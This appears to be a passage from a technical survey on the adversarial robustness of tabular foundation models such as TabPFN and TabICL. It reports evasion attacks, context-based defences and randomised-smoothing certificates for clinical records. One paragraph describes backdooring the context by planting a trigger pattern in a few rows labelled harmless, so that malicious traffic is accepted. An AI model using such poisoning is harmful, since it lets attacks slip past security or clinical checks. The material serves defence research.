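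In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabICL and the second version of TabPFN with CAPGD and CAA. The context held up to 10,000 records, which the attacker could see but not alter. On WiDS, CAA lowered the share of deaths that TabPFN predicted from 70.7% to 30.8%, and TabICL's from 75.5% to 30.5%. Both were much less robust to CAA than the best conventionally trained model, STG, which still predicted 63.6% of deaths. XGBoost predicted 35.7% and TabNet 5.5%.

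The attacker didn't need the exact context. When CAA altered records using only a tenth of it, TabPFN predicted 36.9% of deaths, not much above the 30.8% it predicted when the attacker had the full context. TabICL did better, predicting 50.4%.

The proposed defence splits the context into five parts. It attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as context, then puts the altered records into the context with their correct outcomes. It repeats this for every part, for up to 20 rounds. It always starts from the original records so that the changes don't accumulate. The model's parameters stay the same.

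The table gives the percentage of deaths, or of phishing websites, that the model still recognised. It compares an ordinary context with contexts containing records altered by CAPGD or the stronger CAA.

| Model and context | Deaths, no attack | Deaths, CAA | Phishing, CAPGD | Phishing, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, ordinary | 70.7 | 30.8 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFN, CAPGD records | 70.7 | 42.5 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
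| TabPFN, CAA records | 70.7 | 51.5 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| TabICL, ordinary | 75.5 | 30.5 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL, CAPGD records | 75.5 | 50.3 | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| TabICL, CAA records | 76.2 | 54.7 | 97.0 | 75.6 |

In the phishing results, protection depended heavily on the attack used to build the defence. With CAPGD records in its context, TabPFN correctly classified nearly every phishing site that CAPGD had altered, but it did no better than before against CAA, a weakness that testing only with CAPGD would have missed.

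Changing the context worked better than adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters. Fine-tuning left both models near 31–32% on WiDS, even when it used CAA. Performance on unaltered records fell only slightly, with TabICL's precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) dropping from 32.2% to 29.4%. But adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer still did better under CAA than either foundation model. Djilani and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 for the defence and 0.5 for the attack, so these results, too, probably cover changed measurements but not switched codes.

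A defence that relies on the context also needs the context to be protected. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on network-traffic data. They planted a pattern in 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then accepted as harmless 95.9% of malicious rows that carried the pattern, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed, even when the researchers altered many more context rows. Genuine, correctly labelled rows that resembled the opposite class did no systematic damage when they made up as much as 20% of the context. This suggests that, for a hospital, who can write to the context records matters more than which genuine patients the records describe.

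Nassiri and colleagues also compared an evasion attack with random noise of the same size. On one dataset at the largest budget, noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did. Without this comparison, the attack's high success rate would have seemed to come from its design rather than from the model's fragility.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for TabPFN. Across 49 datasets, its average score was higher than XGBoost's on clean data (0.854 against 0.828) and under all eight kinds of corruption tested, although for one kind the difference was within the margin of error. These corruptions degrade the data as a whole, whereas CAA searches for the worst change to each record. On WiDS, XGBoost did slightly better than TabPFN under CAA, so resistance to general corruption doesn't guarantee resistance to an attack on one patient's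 record.

### A radius for measurements

All the defences above might fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate instead proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. The most general method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of a record and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the result of that vote, not to the original model's prediction.

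For measurements, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning prediction, the vote can't change while the L2 norm of the attacker's change is below this radius, which Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, list among the standard results:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.128. If the 71-year-old's sodium were raised from 132 to 135 mmol/L and her lactate lowered from 2.5 to 1.5, the combined change would have an L2 norm of 0.125. This is slightly less than R, so the certificate would cover it.

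Deleting a code changes the record by an L2 norm of 1. To certify a prediction against this change with σ = 0.5, the model would have to give the same prediction for at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. But if sodium values from 120 to 160 mmol/L are scaled to between 0 and 1, the same noise has a standard deviation of 20 mmol/L, which would make the measurement useless.

### A number of flips for codes

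*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents a certificate based on the number of changed entries. For binary codes, the noise flips each entry with a fixed probability, such as 20%.

Suppose a patient has a heart-failure code and 90% of her noisy copies get the prediction "dies". The code is present in 80% of the copies. If an attacker deletes it from her record, it will be present in only 20%, while the noise in all the other columns stays the same. In the worst case, the model predicts death for every copy with the code and for as few copies without it as possible. To reach 90%, it must predict death for all of the 80% with the code and half of the 20% without it. After the deletion, these groups make up 20% and 80% of the copies, so the vote for death is at least:

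20% + half of 80% = 60%

That is still a majority, so deleting the code can't change the prediction. The same calculation applies to any other single flip, because only the number of changed entries matters. For two flips, the calculation uses the shares of copies in which neither, one or both of those two entries have changed.

| Share predicting death | Guaranteed share after one flip | Guaranteed share after two flips |
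|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 97% | 88% | 52% |

A certificate for one flip requires a share above 87.5%, and a certificate for two flips requires about 96.9%. These thresholds don't depend on the number of codes in the vocabulary, so there is no need to test trillions of combinations.

The noise itself is a serious problem for health records. Flipping 20% of the columns in RETAIN's format would add about 122 false diagnoses to a visit with three real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues use separate probabilities for adding and deleting entries, which can greatly reduce the noise. With 1% for additions and 60% for deletions, however, an average visit would still gain about six false codes and lose about two of its three real ones.

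Their experiments classified papers in a citation network, partly from yes/no features of each paper. Flipping every feature with the same 10% probability gave certificates for an average of 2.03 changes. The separate probabilities of 1% and 60% raised this to 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. The certificates come from samples of noisy copies, so each holds with a stated confidence, here 99%.

Certifying more deletions isn't always desirable in a health record. If a visit contains three diagnosis codes and the certificate covers three deletions, the model must make the same prediction when all three are removed. That may be acceptable if the measurements already indicate that the patient is dying. Otherwise, the model is ignoring the diagnoses.

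### What a mixed record needs

Separate certificates for measurements and codes can each be correct, yet an attack that changes both kinds of input can still succeed. For the patient with two heart-failure codes and two lactate values, lowering the lactates or deleting the codes alone left the flag in place, but doing both removed it.

Horváth and colleagues produced the first certificate that covers numbers and categories together. Their models average the outputs of many decision stumps, each of which looks at a single feature. Suppose such a model averages four outputs and predicts death when the average is above 0.5. The heart-failure code contributes 0.8 when present and 0.3 when absent, so deleting it lowers the average by 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. If no other code change has a larger effect, an average above 0.625 will stay above 0.5 after any one code change. The method adds noise only to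 the measurements and checks how often the average exceeds 0.625. If it does so in 90% of the noisy copies with σ = 0.1, the prediction stays the same under any one code change combined with any measurement change below 0.128.

Horváth and colleagues can calculate the share of passing copies exactly, without sampling, because each stump depends on one feature. For the same reason, their models can't represent a danger that arises only when two drugs are combined. A neural network can represent such a danger, so defending it would need random noise on codes and measurements at once, and a proof that accounts for both. Bojchevski and colleagues' proof combines separate limits for a graph's links and its features, but both are binary.

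A certificate for a full health record would also need to count changes as they occur in the hospital. Deleting one lactate result changes a mask entry and can alter every filled-in lactate value. A limit of one or two changed columns would not cover this deletion, even though a missing test result is among the most common changes to a record.
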